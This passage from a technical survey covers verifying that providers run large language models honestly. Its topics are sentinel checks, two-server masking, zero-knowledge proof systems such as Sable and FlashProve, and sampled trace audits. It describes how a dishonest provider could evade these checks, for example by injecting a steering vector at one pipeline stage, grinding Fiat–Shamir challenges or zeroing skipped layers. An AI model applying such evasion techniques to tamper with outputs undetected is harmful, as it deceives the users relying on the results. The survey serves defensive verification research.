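2. The user inserts the sentinels at random positions in the prompt and sets the attention rules so that the sentinels and the real prompt can't affect each other.
3. The parties run the model on the hidden input and return the scores for every position.
4. The user compares the scores at the sentinel positions with the list.

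In tests on small Llama and Qwen models, honest runs differed from each other by at most 10.9, measured as the sum of absolute differences between scores. A model fine-tuned for a single step differed by at least 471, and an 8-bit version by at least 3,499. Pal and colleagues recommend a threshold of 15 to 20, so a provider that uses a cheaper model for the whole request would fail the check.

The sentinels protect the other tokens only if the cheating affects every position. In a prompt of 128 tokens with three sentinels, a dishonest party that alters one position at random has a 98% chance of missing the sentinels. Pal and colleagues describe this weakness for a provider that skips a token to save work. To address it, they mix one of 100 noise patterns into the embeddings of the real tokens, then use a small trained predictor to identify the pattern from each final hidden state. A provider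 that skipped a token would have to guess the pattern and would have a 1% chance of being right.

A provider can add $v$ without guessing. In many multi-party schemes, the parties' shares add up to the hidden state, so one party can shift the state by adding $v$ to its own share, even if it can't read the state. The noise pattern still passes through the model, and the predictor may well recognize it. Pal and colleagues tested substituted and approximated models but not this attack.

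False alarms are also a problem. The predictor is right about 99% of the time, and the user accepts a run only if the predictor is right at every position. The paper's formula treats positions as independent, so under it an honest run on 128 tokens would pass only 28% of the time. The real pass rate may be higher if the predictor's mistakes tend to occur together.

The title's claim that verification becomes cheap applies only to users who are already paying for privacy. The check adds three tokens to the prompt, but the private computation is slow. Pal and colleagues measured these times for Llama-2-7B on an A100 GPU, with zkLLM, a cryptographic proof system, for comparison:

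| Reply length | Private inference with the check | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 22 seconds | 370 seconds |
| 10 tokens | 228 seconds | 3,889 seconds |
| 100 tokens | 38 minutes | 10 hours |

The scheme also fails if all the parties collude, whereas zkLLM's proofs don't depend on the parties' honesty. Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need for several parties by letting a single provider compute on encrypted data, but it is even slower. One system took about ten minutes to process 128 tokens with a model of only 110 million parameters.

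### Two servers that must not collude

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a much faster design that uses two servers. Both servers may be malicious, as long as they do not collude.

In a simple version of masking with two servers, the client doesn't have to compute the product for the mask itself. It sends the masked input $x + z$ to one server and the mask $z$ to the other, then subtracts the second result from the first to get the product for $x$. Neither server alone can read $x$, but if they compared their messages, they could subtract $z$ and recover $x$.

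In the protocol by Gupta and colleagues, the client has servers compute the matrix-vector products and checks the results with data that the model's owner publishes alongside the weights. The servers do no work beyond ordinary inference. The protocol is about 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA, the private inference system that Pal and colleagues used for their measurements. If that ratio held in Pal and colleagues' test, a token would take about 2 seconds instead of 22. A client using Llama-2-70B needs 179 MB of local storage, compared with 140 GB to run the model itself.

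The check relies on stronger assumptions than Freivalds' test does. Merbaum and colleagues point out that whoever prepares the check data must not collude with the server doing the computation. They also note that the check is sound only against attackers with limited computing power, whereas the bound for Freivalds' test holds against any attacker. The first assumption matters more in practice. If the company that publishes a model also runs one of the servers, the client can't rely on that company's check data to detect tampering on that server.

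## Cryptographic proofs of the whole computation

In Maverick, the client has to download the output of every matrix product and redo all the steps in between. A cryptographic proof shifts that work to the provider, who runs the model and produces evidence that the whole run was correct. The verifier needs neither the weights nor a GPU and doesn't have to trust any of the provider's machines. But producing the proof takes much more computation than running the model.

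### What the provider proves

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a proof system for open-weight models and defines exactly what each proof covers. The statement to be proved has four parts:

- a commitment to the weights
- the prompt and the reply, token by token
- the sampling temperature, the maximum length and the tokens that end a reply
- a random number from the client, which helps determine the seed for sampling

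The provider proves that the committed weights turn this prompt into exactly this reply, with each stage satisfying $h_j = M_j(h_{j-1})$ with no tolerance. If worker 3's $v$ changes even one token of the reply, the statement is false and nobody can feasibly prove it, however small $v$ is and however rarely worker 3 cheats. Controlling the machine doesn't help the attacker, because the verifier doesn't rely on a key that an administrator or malicious firmware could steal.

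The client must get the weight commitment from someone other than the provider, because the provider could commit to altered weights and then produce valid proofs for replies computed with them. With an open-weight model, anyone can recompute the commitment. The client also needs the full token sequence, including any system prompt that the provider adds, or a hidden instruction could shape the reply.

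Without the rule for ending a reply, every beginning of a correct reply would also count as correct, so the provider could cut answers short. The client's random number stops the provider from picking a convenient seed, but the provider could still refuse to answer until the client sends a number that suits it. Solberg therefore suggests that clients count refusals.

### Soundness, zero knowledge and short proofs

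As for soundness, Solberg puts the chance that a false statement passes Sable's verifier at about one in $10^{31}$ per attempt.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a small random sample of the encoded weights, and after about 19,000 proofs a client could reconstruct all of them. This is a problem only if the weights are secret.

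A proof is short if it is much smaller than a full record of the computation. For a 32-billion-parameter model and 4,096 tokens, Sable's intermediate values would take up over 300 GB. The proof is 134.8 MiB, about 2,000 times smaller, but still too large to send with every chat reply.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. Sending the verifier all 300 GB would be sound, because the verifier could recheck every step, but the proof would be neither short nor zero-knowledge.

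### Arithmetic in a finite field

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a prime $p$, which form a finite field. Like the message tags described earlier, they rely on the fact that two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points of the field. Comparing the polynomials at one random point therefore almost always reveals a difference.

But a model works with ordinary numbers, and an equation can hold modulo $p$ without being true. Suppose the provider has to halve 7 and round down. It proves the result by giving a quotient $q$ and a remainder $s$, either 0 or 1, such that

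$$7 = 2q + s .$$

The correct answer is $q = 3$ and $s = 1$. Modulo 101, $q = 54$ and $s = 0$ also work, because 108 leaves a remainder of 7. The verifier can exclude the second pair by requiring $q$ to be below 50. The right side is then at most 99, so it can't wrap around.

Sable uses the prime $2^{31} - 2^{24} + 1$, about 2.1 billion. Numbers below it fit in one machine word, which makes the arithmetic fast, but sums inside a language model come close to this limit, so almost every step needs a range check. In one test, Solberg forged a normalization step that relied on values wrapping around the prime. The verifier rejected the forgery, but accepted it after Solberg removed a single range check. Some older systems use primes of around 255 bits, which leave plenty of room for the sums but make every multiplication slower.

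### The sumcheck protocol

The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992, lets a verifier check a sum without adding up its terms. Take the polynomial

$$g(x,y) = 1 + 3x + 2y + 4xy .$$

The provider claims that its values at the four points where $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1 add up to 18. All arithmetic is modulo 101.

1. The provider adds $g(x,0)$ and $g(x,1)$ without fixing $x$, and sends the result, $10x + 4$.
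2. The verifier evaluates this at 0 and 1, gets 4 and 14, and confirms that they add up to 18. It then draws a random value for $x$, say 5, at which the line equals 54.
3. The provider sends $g(5,y)$, which is $22y + 16$.
4. The verifier gets 16 and 38 at 0 and 1, which add up to 54. It draws a random value for $y$, say 7, at which the line equals 170, or 69 modulo 101.
5. The verifier computes $g(5,7)$ itself, also gets 69, and accepts.

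Suppose the provider claims a sum of 19. The correct line, $10x + 4$, would fail the check in step 2, so the provider has to send a different one, such as $11x + 4$. At $x = 5$ this equals 59 instead of 54. The provider then has to send another false line in step 3 to support 59, and the verifier's calculation in step 5 will almost certainly not match that line. Two different lines cross at one point at most, so the chance that a false claim escapes detection is at most 1 in 101 in each round and at most 2 in 101 overall.

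For a polynomial with $n$ variables and degree at most $d$ in each, the bound is

$$\Pr[\text{a false sum passes}] \le \frac{nd}{|\mathbb{F}|},$$

where $|\mathbb{F}|$ is the number of values from which the verifier draws. Sable draws from an extension of its field with about $2^{124}$ values.

The protocol saves the verifier no work when the sum has four terms. But with 20 variables the sum has over a million terms, and the verifier still only has to check 20 short polynomials and evaluate $g$ once.

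The protocol as described requires the verifier to take part in every round. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes this requirement by replacing each random draw with a hash of everything the provider has sent so far. The provider can't predict a draw before fixing the messages that determine it, and anyone can check the finished proof later. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens contains about 506,000 such draws.

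### From the reply back to the prompt

Take the matrices from the section on cheaper checks:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a 2×2 matrix with rows and columns numbered 0 and 1, a polynomial can match every entry at those positions and also have values between and beyond them. Its row at position $x$ is $(1-x)$ times row 0 plus $x$ times row 1, and columns work the same way.

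Suppose the verifier draws row position 2 and column position 3. Row 2 of $A$ is $-(1,2) + 2(3,4)$, or $(5,6)$. Column 3 of $B$ is $-2(5,7) + 3(6,8)$, or $(8,10)$. If $C$ is the correct product, its value at this position must be

$$5 \times 8 + 6 \times 10 = 100 .$$

The value is indeed 100, since row 2 of $C$ is $(67,78)$ and $-2 \times 67 + 3 \times 78 = 100$. If the verifier drew its positions from a large field, an error in any entry of $C$ would almost certainly change this value. This check resembles Freivalds' test, with random weights on both sides.

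The sum above has two terms, but for hidden states of 8,192 numbers it would have 8,192. The sumcheck protocol handles a sum of that size in 13 rounds. At the end, the verifier needs only one value of $A$'s polynomial and one of $B$'s.

$B$ contains weights, so the provider reveals its value and proves that it matches the weight commitment. To do this, Sable expands the committed numbers with an error-correcting code, builds Merkle trees over the result, and reveals the entries at 153 random positions. $A$ came from an earlier step, so its value becomes the next claim to prove. The proof thus works backward from the reply through every layer to the prompt, which the verifier already knows.

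Matrix products account for most of the computation in ordinary inference, but proving them takes little extra computation. For a 4,096-token prompt and an 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix, the sumcheck adds on the order of 100 million operations to the product's 270 billion multiplications. Sable spends almost all of its proving time committing to intermediate values and checking the steps between the products.

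### Lookup tables

Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, requires exponentials, and normalization requires inverse square roots. A finite field has neither, so proof systems usually compute these functions in advance for every allowed input and store the results in a table. The provider then proves that each input-output pair it used is in the table.

Suppose a token has attention scores of 7, 5 and 4. Softmax subtracts each score from the largest, which leaves 0, 2 and 3. A table of $1024\,e^{-x}$, rounded to whole numbers, gives 1024, 139 and 51. These add up to 1214, so the three weights are 84.3%, 11.4% and 4.2%, within 0.1 percentage points of the exact values.

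The provider also has to prove that 7 is the largest score. Sable's table contains only differences of zero or more. If the provider claimed a smaller maximum, such as 5, the score of 7 would give a difference of −2, which isn't in the table. To rule out a maximum that is too large, the provider has to point to a position whose score equals the claimed maximum.

The table check itself relies on a method called LogUp. Let $a_1, \dots, a_N$ be the values that the provider looked up, and let $m_v$ be the number of times it used table entry $v$. If every value is in the table $T$, then

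$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{Z-a_i} = \sum_{v \in T} \frac{m_v}{Z-v} .$$

With a table of 2, 3 and 5 and lookups of 2, 5 and 2, both sides equal $2/(Z-2) + 1/(Z-5)$. If the provider uses a 4, the left side gains the term $1/(Z-4)$, which nothing on the right can match, so the two sides differ for nearly every $Z$. The verifier draws $Z$ only after the provider has committed to its values. To check a pair $(x, y)$, the provider first combines it into a single number $x + \beta y$, where $\beta$ is another random draw.

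LogUp misses the false value if the provider uses it exactly $p$ times, because the extra terms add up to $p/(Z-4)$, which is zero modulo $p$. Sable makes 108 billion lookups for 4,096 tokens, about 50 times its prime $p$, so a provider could do this. Sable therefore splits the lookups into 103 groups, each with fewer than $p$ lookups, and checks each group against the table separately.

### NanoZK's layer proofs

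A single proof of a whole model can take a lot of memory. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs with hashes.

For layer $\ell$, the provider makes a commitment $B_\ell$ to the hidden states $h_\ell$ and computes

$$c_\ell = H(c_{\ell-1} \,\|\, B_\ell \,\|\, \ell),$$

where $H$ is the hash function SHA-256 and $\|$ joins data end to end. The layer's proof shows that the provider knows hidden states matching the commitments on both sides of the layer, and that the committed weights turn one into the other. The verifier checks every layer's proof, confirms that each layer starts from the hash with which the previous one ended, and compares the last hash with the reply. It never sees the weights or the hidden states.

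The layer proofs show that the hidden states are correct, which hashes alone cannot do. In the five-worker pipeline, each worker could prove its own layers. Workers 4 and 5 could do this honestly, but worker 3 would have to prove the false claim that its layers turn $h_2$ into $h_3 + v$. The missing or invalid proof would identify worker 3.

Splitting the proof by layer hardly weakens it, since with 32 layers a false run passes with probability at most about $3 \times 10^{-37}$. The proofs are small, totaling about 83 KB for a 12-layer model. Separate machines could prove different layers at the same time, although proving layers in parallel on a single processor was only 2.66 times as fast.

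Wang has not yet shown that NanoZK works at a useful scale. The largest complete layer that Wang measured had hidden states of 128 numbers and took 94 seconds on a CPU. For the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, Wang projects 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, or about 14 minutes for all 12.

A verifier with little time could check only the layers most sensitive to small changes. Wang presents this as a way to save effort, not a security guarantee, because an attacker who knows which layers the verifier skips can tamper with them.

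*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides the model into even smaller parts. It provides a proof method for each of a set of reusable operators, which developers can combine for models with different architectures.

### From small networks to 32 billion parameters

In 2017, Zahra Ghodsi, Tianyu Gu and Siddharth Garg used the sumcheck protocol in SafetyNets to verify neural networks with three and four layers. Their networks used squaring instead of the usual activation functions, so the proofs needed no lookup tables. They reported little extra computation for both client and server. But this approach doesn't work for standard language models, which depend on softmax.

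GPT-2 later became a common test case. According to Wang, the ZKML system took about an hour on a processor to prove a run of this model. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to under 25 seconds and reports a 185-fold speedup over ZKML.

Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) object in *DeepProve* that zkGPT is only a partial implementation that covers a single token. DeepProve covers every token of a reply, at about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's newer Gemma 3. Several machines together reached 1,855 tokens per minute, and verification took 1 to 3.7 seconds. DeepProve uses the same shortcut as re-execution by prefill, proving that the finished sequence is correct instead of proving each step that generated it.

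Proofs of larger models began with zkLLM, which Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented in 2024. It took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Gailly and colleagues consider zkLLM partial too, and say it focuses on components such as softmax. Solberg treats it as a proof of the whole model and compares it with newer systems. The last column of the table divides the proving time by the number of tokens and the number of parameters used per token, to allow for the different workloads.

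| System and model | Tokens | GPU | Time | Zero knowledge | Picoseconds per parameter and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama-2-13B | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | yes | 30.2 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | no | 0.69 |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | no | 6.27 |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | yes | 0.56 |

By this measure, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM on Qwen2.5-32B, depending on the workload. Better methods account for only part of this improvement, because Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's and a higher clock speed, and Sable doesn't hide the weights.

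In Sable's own results, the proving time per parameter used is nine times as high for Qwen3-30B-A3B as for Qwen2.5-32B, although the proof as a whole takes slightly less time. This is because Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token. Its proof still has to cover the commitment to all the weights, and attention takes no less work than in other models.

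Proving time also depends on sequence length, because attention compares every token with all earlier ones. A proof for one sequence of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds, while a single proof covering four sequences of 4,096 tokens took 253 seconds.

### What a proof costs in practice

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the same work in Solberg's own serving software, and about 90 times as long as in SGLang running an 8-bit version of the model.

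These ratios come from requests with a long prompt and a reply of only 16 tokens. Longer replies change the comparison, because decoding is slow while proving time depends almost entirely on the total number of tokens. For a prompt of 3,584 tokens and a reply of 512, the proof would still take about 92 seconds. Based on Solberg's measurements, serving this request by itself takes about 20 seconds, so the proof would take less than five times as long. But a server that handles 32 requests at once spends only about 2.4 seconds of GPU time on each, so the ratio returns to around 40.

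At public GPU prices, the proof costs 6.4 cents. A provider handling a million such requests a day would need over 1,000 GPUs for the proofs alone, at about $64,000 a day. Proving every casual chat therefore makes little sense, but 6.4 cents is very little for a medical opinion or a change to production code.

The client also has to wait for the proof. Serving one of the short-reply requests takes under two seconds, but the proof arrives about a minute and a half later. Checking it takes another 19 seconds on one processor core.

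Solberg hopes to shrink the proofs by recursion, in which a second proof shows that a verifier would accept the first one. The client would then check only the small second proof. Solberg has built the part that proves the hash computations and estimates that these would add about 6% to the proving time for 4,096 tokens. Other parts are missing, so for now Sable suits auditors who can handle proofs of over 100 MiB.

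### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for much larger models, on November 2, 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes two threats that such proofs would counter: a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money, and an attacker who tampers with the tokens.

FlashProve can prove runs of Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 16 billion of its roughly 400 billion parameters per token. According to Solberg, FlashProve handles 1,024-token windows in batches of 24, at about 111 tokens per second on an H100. That rate counts all the tokens in the windows, but by default each proof checks only the single token that follows its window. A batch takes 223 seconds and checks 24 tokens, or about one every nine seconds.

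An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser rule than greedy decoding. This could matter for targeted tampering, since an attacker may be able to swap one token for another that the rule also permits. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling and accepts replies that the provider has cut short, while Sable covers both cases.

FlashProve is better in other respects. Its proofs hide the weights and take up about 18.8 MB per request, a seventh the size of Sable's smallest proof for Qwen2.5-32B. The proof checker Lean has verified the mathematical argument that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. This rules out errors in the argument, but the developers have only tested the programs that implement the protocol, so those could still contain bugs.

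Hiding the weights also limits what a client can verify. A client can check that a commitment matches published weights, but if the weights are secret, it can only confirm that the same committed model produced every reply. If the provider tampered with the weights before committing to them, all its proofs would still be valid. Someone with access to the weights, such as an auditor, would have to examine the model and vouch for the commitment.

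*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Sable's overhead rises from 50 to 90 times when the baseline is a faster serving program, so the reported overheads don't show that FlashProve is less efficient than Sable.

### The integer version of the model

The main objection to these proofs is that they cover an integer version of the model, while most providers serve a floating-point version. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) found that imitating floating-point arithmetic inside a proof could make proving more than 1,200 times slower. The proof would also have to specify the order of the additions in every sum.

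Sable's conversion program turns the original weights into 8-bit integers. The inputs to each matrix product also use 8 bits, and the hidden states between layers use 24. Every rounding step has exactly one permitted result. The program is public and takes less than four minutes on one GPU, so anyone can repeat the conversion. Different hardware may occasionally round a number differently.

Solberg compared the integer versions with the original BF16 models on Wikipedia text and two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (grade-school math problems). The table includes one FP8 version for comparison.

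| Model and version | Same top token as BF16 | Increase in perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, BF16 | – | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, FP8 | 95.5% | 0.7% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, integer | 86.3% | 8.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, BF16 | – | – | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, integer | 82.4% | 6.6% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, BF16 | – | – | 79.6% | 92.7% |
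| Qwen3-30B-A3B, integer | 88.7% | 1.9% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

The benchmark losses, between 0.6 and 1.7 percentage points, are smaller than the number of changed tokens might suggest. Many of these changes probably occur at near-ties, where either token would do.

The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B gives a different top token than the BF16 model at 13.7% of positions, so a long reply from the BF16 model would almost certainly contain some token that the integer version wouldn't produce. A provider therefore can't serve the BF16 model and prove its replies afterward with Sable.

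FlashProve has the same limitation. Its integer version of Llama 4 Maverick picks a different token than the 16-bit model does at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. These figures are lower than Sable's, but they come from a different model, so we can't tell from them which conversion is better.

The provider can meet this objection by serving the integer version, so that the proof covers exactly what the client receives. Solberg wrote serving software to test this. For a single request, it generated 27.5 tokens per second, compared with 25.3 for FP8 and 21.0 for BF16 in SGLang. With 32 requests at once, it was slower than FP8, generating 428.5 tokens per second against 542.0, and it took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

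This answers the objection for verification, though some quality is still lost. Clients can weigh that loss against the value of a proof, but benchmark averages don't capture every difference. On GSM8K, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of 1,319 answers in a chatty, step-by-step style, while the BF16 model did so in 92. Anyone who relies on tests of the original model, including safety tests, would have to repeat them on the integer version.

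The integer version may also fail on some inputs. If an intermediate value leaves its permitted range, the result is undefined and an honest provider has to stop. This didn't happen in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 long sequences designed to cause it. An attacker with the weights could still search for such an input, but it would make the provider refuse the request rather than produce a false proof.

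Better conversions should narrow the quality gap. For the two Qwen3 models, Solberg removed 23% and 53% of the excess perplexity (on a logarithmic scale) by dividing the available precision differently between attention's queries, which represent the current token, and its keys. This did not increase proving time. For Qwen2.5-32B, using 12 bits instead of 8 for the queries and keys would remove 37% of the gap, but Solberg estimates it would increase proving time by 30 to 68%.

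Yoon and colleagues tested nine models and also found that the precision of activations matters much more than that of weights. In their tests, lookup tables could be the largest source of error, especially the table of inverse square roots in several large models. Making that table alone more precise restored nearly all the lost quality. Wang measured almost no loss from tables with 65,536 entries, but tested models of at most a few billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones. In Sable, replacing the softmax tables with exact arithmetic didn't help, perhaps because its table of exponentials already has over eight million entries.

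## Proofs that check a random sample of steps

A complete proof takes the provider roughly 40 to 95 times as much computation as generating the reply. One way to reduce this is to check only a random sample of the run's steps. Unlike an audit of a random share of requests, this can cover every reply, though it checks only part of each one.

### Commit, challenge, open

Suppose one provider runs all five steps of the arithmetic pipeline and adds 1 at step 3. Its results are 3, 6, 4, 12 and 17, while an honest run gives 3, 6, 3, 9 and 14. A sampled check works as follows:

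1. The provider commits to the input and all five results, for example with a Merkle root.
2. A random number that the provider couldn't predict selects one step as the challenge.
3. The provider opens that step by revealing its input and output, and the verifier recomputes it.

Only step 3 is false, so the check catches the provider one time in five.

The provider has to commit to its values before it learns which step the verifier will check. If it knew in advance that the verifier would pick step 3, it could commit to 3, 6, 3, 12 and 17. Step 3 would then be correct, the output would still be 17, and the false step would be step 4, which the verifier would not check.

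A provider that can draw the challenge repeatedly can cheat even if it has to commit first. Under the Fiat–Shamir transform, the challenge is a hash of the commitment, so a dishonest provider can commit, see which steps the hash selects, and change the commitment slightly if any of them are false. This is called grinding. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2. If half of the steps are false and the verifier samples 20, a false run goes undetected about once in a million attempts, which would take less than four hours at that speed.

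One remedy is to take the challenge from a source outside the provider, such as the client or a public source of random numbers. Before the challenge is drawn, someone other than the provider must record exactly one commitment for the request. Lim and Yong add that retries must not give the provider a new challenge. The other remedy is to sample so many steps that grinding becomes impractical.

If a share $s$ of the work is wrong, $k$ independent samples catch it with probability

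$$1-(1-s)^k .$$

Complete proofs also rely on a limited number of random checks, but they first encode the data so that one wrong value changes a large part of what the verifier samples. Lim and Yong point out that their sampled trace has no such encoding. In their run of Llama-2-70B, the provider proved the first and last chunks and three chunks chosen at random from the other 161. If one of those 161 chunks had been false, the sample would have had a 1.9% chance of including it. Proving the five chunks took 21 minutes.

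### Random paths through a trace

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to its trace, which contains every number the model computed. The verifier recomputes a few of those numbers instead of checking a proof of each sampled step. The verifier already holds a commitment to the correct weights, so the provider must also open the weights needed for each check.

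The verifier starts at a random output number and recomputes it from its parents, the numbers in the previous layer that feed into it. It then picks one of those parents at random, recomputes it the same way, and repeats this until it reaches the input.

Suppose an output number is twice its first parent plus its second parent. If the parents are 3 and 4 and the provider claims an output of 11, the verifier computes 10 and rejects the claim. The provider could instead claim that the second parent was 5, so that the output check passes. The 5 would then be inconsistent with the second parent's own parents, but the verifier would notice only if its path went through the second parent, which happens half the time.

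Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking single numbers anywhere in the trace. In their experiments, differences between models showed up mainly in later layers, so a check of a number in an early layer would usually pass. A path, by contrast, always links the claimed output to the input, which the client knows.

They compared the method with zkLLM, a system for complete proofs, using Llama-2-7B on the same computer:

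| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Committing or proving | 5.8 ms | 388 s |
| Verification | 12.4 ms | 2.36 s |
| Proof size | 3.4 MB | 0.18 MB |

The path method is far faster because the provider only hashes values it has already computed. But it reveals some of the weights and activations, and it proves much less.

Its security argument covers a provider that runs a different model and commits to that model's actual trace. The argument rests on a separability assumption: if two models give sufficiently different outputs for the same prompt, their traces also differ by at least a certain amount. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{sep}}$ be the probability that this fails, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{tst}}$ be the probability that the path test misses a trace that does differ this much. The other model then passes with probability at most

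$$\varepsilon_{\text{sep}}+\varepsilon_{\text{tst}} .$$

Nobody has proved the assumption for a real language model, so the evidence for it is experimental. Anchuri and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base version it was trained from. The average difference along the sampled paths rose from about 0.01 in the first block to 0.27 in the last, and no path looked the same in both models. This supports using the test against model substitution.

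The argument does not cover an attacker who runs the right model but edits one hidden state. Anchuri and colleagues leave protecting language models against arbitrary cheating as an open problem. They note that if an attacker changes one number in a layer of $N$, checking a single path detects the change with probability at most $1/N$. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, that limit is about 0.02%.

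A steering vector is easier to find than that, because it usually changes all the numbers in a hidden state. If worker 3 adds $v$ at every token, any path crosses the altered layer and should reveal the change, provided the change exceeds the rounding tolerance. But an attacker who knows about the test can look for an edit that changes only a few numbers, or alter only one token.

Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge traces. In one attack, they swapped the scores of the most and least likely tokens and searched for activations that would produce the swapped scores. The forged activations always differed from the honest ones by at least 0.031. However, the verifier doesn't measure that difference, so a forged trace can be far from the honest one and still pass most of the checks along a path. In the tampered pipeline, for example, the 12 after step 4 is far from the honest 9, but it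 passes the check because it is exactly three times the step's input.

### TensorCommitments

In TensorCommitments (Baser et al.), the provider treats the hidden states after every block of the model as values of a polynomial and commits to that polynomial. The polynomial has several variables, which match the dimensions of the data, although one would be enough. For 4,096 values, using two variables instead of one reduced the time to find the polynomial from 4.1 seconds to 0.125 seconds.

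To see how the provider opens one value, take the polynomial $f(x) = x^2 + 1$ and the claim that $f(2) = 5$. If the claim is true, $f(x) - 5$ is divisible by $x - 2$, and indeed

$$x^2 - 4 = (x-2)(x+2) .$$

The provider commits to the quotient, $x + 2$, and the verifier checks the equation at a secret point hidden in the public parameters. For a false claim, such as $f(2) = 6$, no polynomial works as the quotient. But anyone who knew the secret point could forge a quotient that satisfies the equation there. Clients therefore have to trust that whoever generated the parameters deleted the secret point.

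To check an opened value, the verifier has the provider open the inputs it depends on, recomputes the value from those inputs and the public weights, and confirms that the two match within a tolerance. The verifier checks only selected layers, favoring those where, judging by the weights, small changes would affect the output most. A provider that knew this ranking could tamper with other layers, so the verifier sometimes picks layers at random after the provider has committed.

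Suppose the verifier selects the altered layer with probability $p$, a share $\rho$ of that layer's values is wrong, and the verifier checks $k$ values there. It catches the provider with probability at least

$$p\,\big[1-(1-\rho)^k\big] .$$

If $p$ is 20% and $v$ changes every value in the layer, the chance of detection is 20% no matter how many values the verifier checks. With the same $p$, if only one value in 8,192 is wrong and the verifier checks 100, the chance is 0.24%.

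The 96% detection rate mentioned earlier comes from tests on LLaMA2-13B, in which TOPLOC detected 82.6% of attacks. Baser and colleagues added noise inside the model or swapped names and adjectives in the prompt, and also used the attacks from TOPLOC's evaluation. Their audits detected 94.9 to 96.3% of attacks on three newer models. For an inference that took 10.2 seconds, the provider needed an extra 98.6 milliseconds and the verifier needed 12 milliseconds, without a GPU.

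These are good results for a check that takes so little computation, but most of the attacks probably disturbed a large part of the run. In the experiments on layer selection, for example, the attacks altered a random half of the layers, so checking just two random layers would have caught an altered one about three times in four. The 96% is therefore weak evidence about whether the check would catch an attacker who edits a single layer.

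### FlashProve-Next

Sable and FlashProve prove runs of an integer version of the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), which is independent of FlashProve, instead proves facts about the floating-point run that produced the reply. The serving software records the inputs and outputs of the model's operators as it generates the text. Afterwards, the provider commits to this record, a challenge selects some steps, and the provider proves in zero knowledge that those steps are correct. The client doesn't see the weights, the system prompt or any hidden reasoning.

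For each operator, the provider commits in advance to a limit on its rounding error, and a public cap prevents it from choosing a very loose one. The proof checks that the operator's recorded output is within this limit of a reference result computed from its recorded input. For example, storing a number in BF16 can change it by up to one part in 256. If that were the only source of error and the exact result were 2, the recorded output could be between about 1.992 and 2.008. Because each check starts from the recorded input, errors from earlier steps don't accumulate, as with stage-by-stage recomputation.

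False rejections would harm privacy as well as reliability, because whether an honest provider could prove a reply would depend on its hidden activations. A client could then learn about those activations by sending many requests and noting which proofs fail. Song therefore aims for limits that an honest run never exceeds. In tests of five models on a recent Nvidia GPU, none of 1.85 million matrix-product and expert computations or 1.96 million results from other operators exceeded the limits.

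With PyTorch's default settings, however, long matrix products in Qwen3-0.6B exceeded the limits in 2,268 of 3,024 cases, by up to 31 times. The GPU library caused this by rounding partial sums to BF16. The provider has to turn off this rounding and compute the token scores in 32-bit precision. Together, these changes reduced throughput by 1.2 to 2.7%.

Checking steps separately can also miss skipped layers. A provider that skips a layer can record its inputs as zero, and the layer's products pass because any matrix times zero is zero. Song skipped every other layer of Qwen3-0.6B this way, which saved 38% of the computation, but only 0.01% of the work counted as wrong.

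FlashProve-Next therefore counts a step as wrong if any of its inputs, up to three sublayers back, was wrong. Under this rule, running another model or a quantized version made all of the work count as wrong. For skipped layers, Song reports the share of work counted as wrong as 98.7% in one place and 38% in another. The difference matters because the default guarantee applies only when at least 50% of the work is wrong.

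The guarantee does not cover a related trick, in which a provider could set the prompt's hidden states to zero above the sixth of 80 layers. Song estimates that this would save about 70% of the work on the prompt, while only about 4% of the work would count as wrong. The effect on the quality of replies is unknown.

The table shows how long the proofs took, including preparation.

| Model and GPU | Samples | Time | Proof size | Verification |
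|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, RTX 4070 Ti Super | 315 | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12.0 s |
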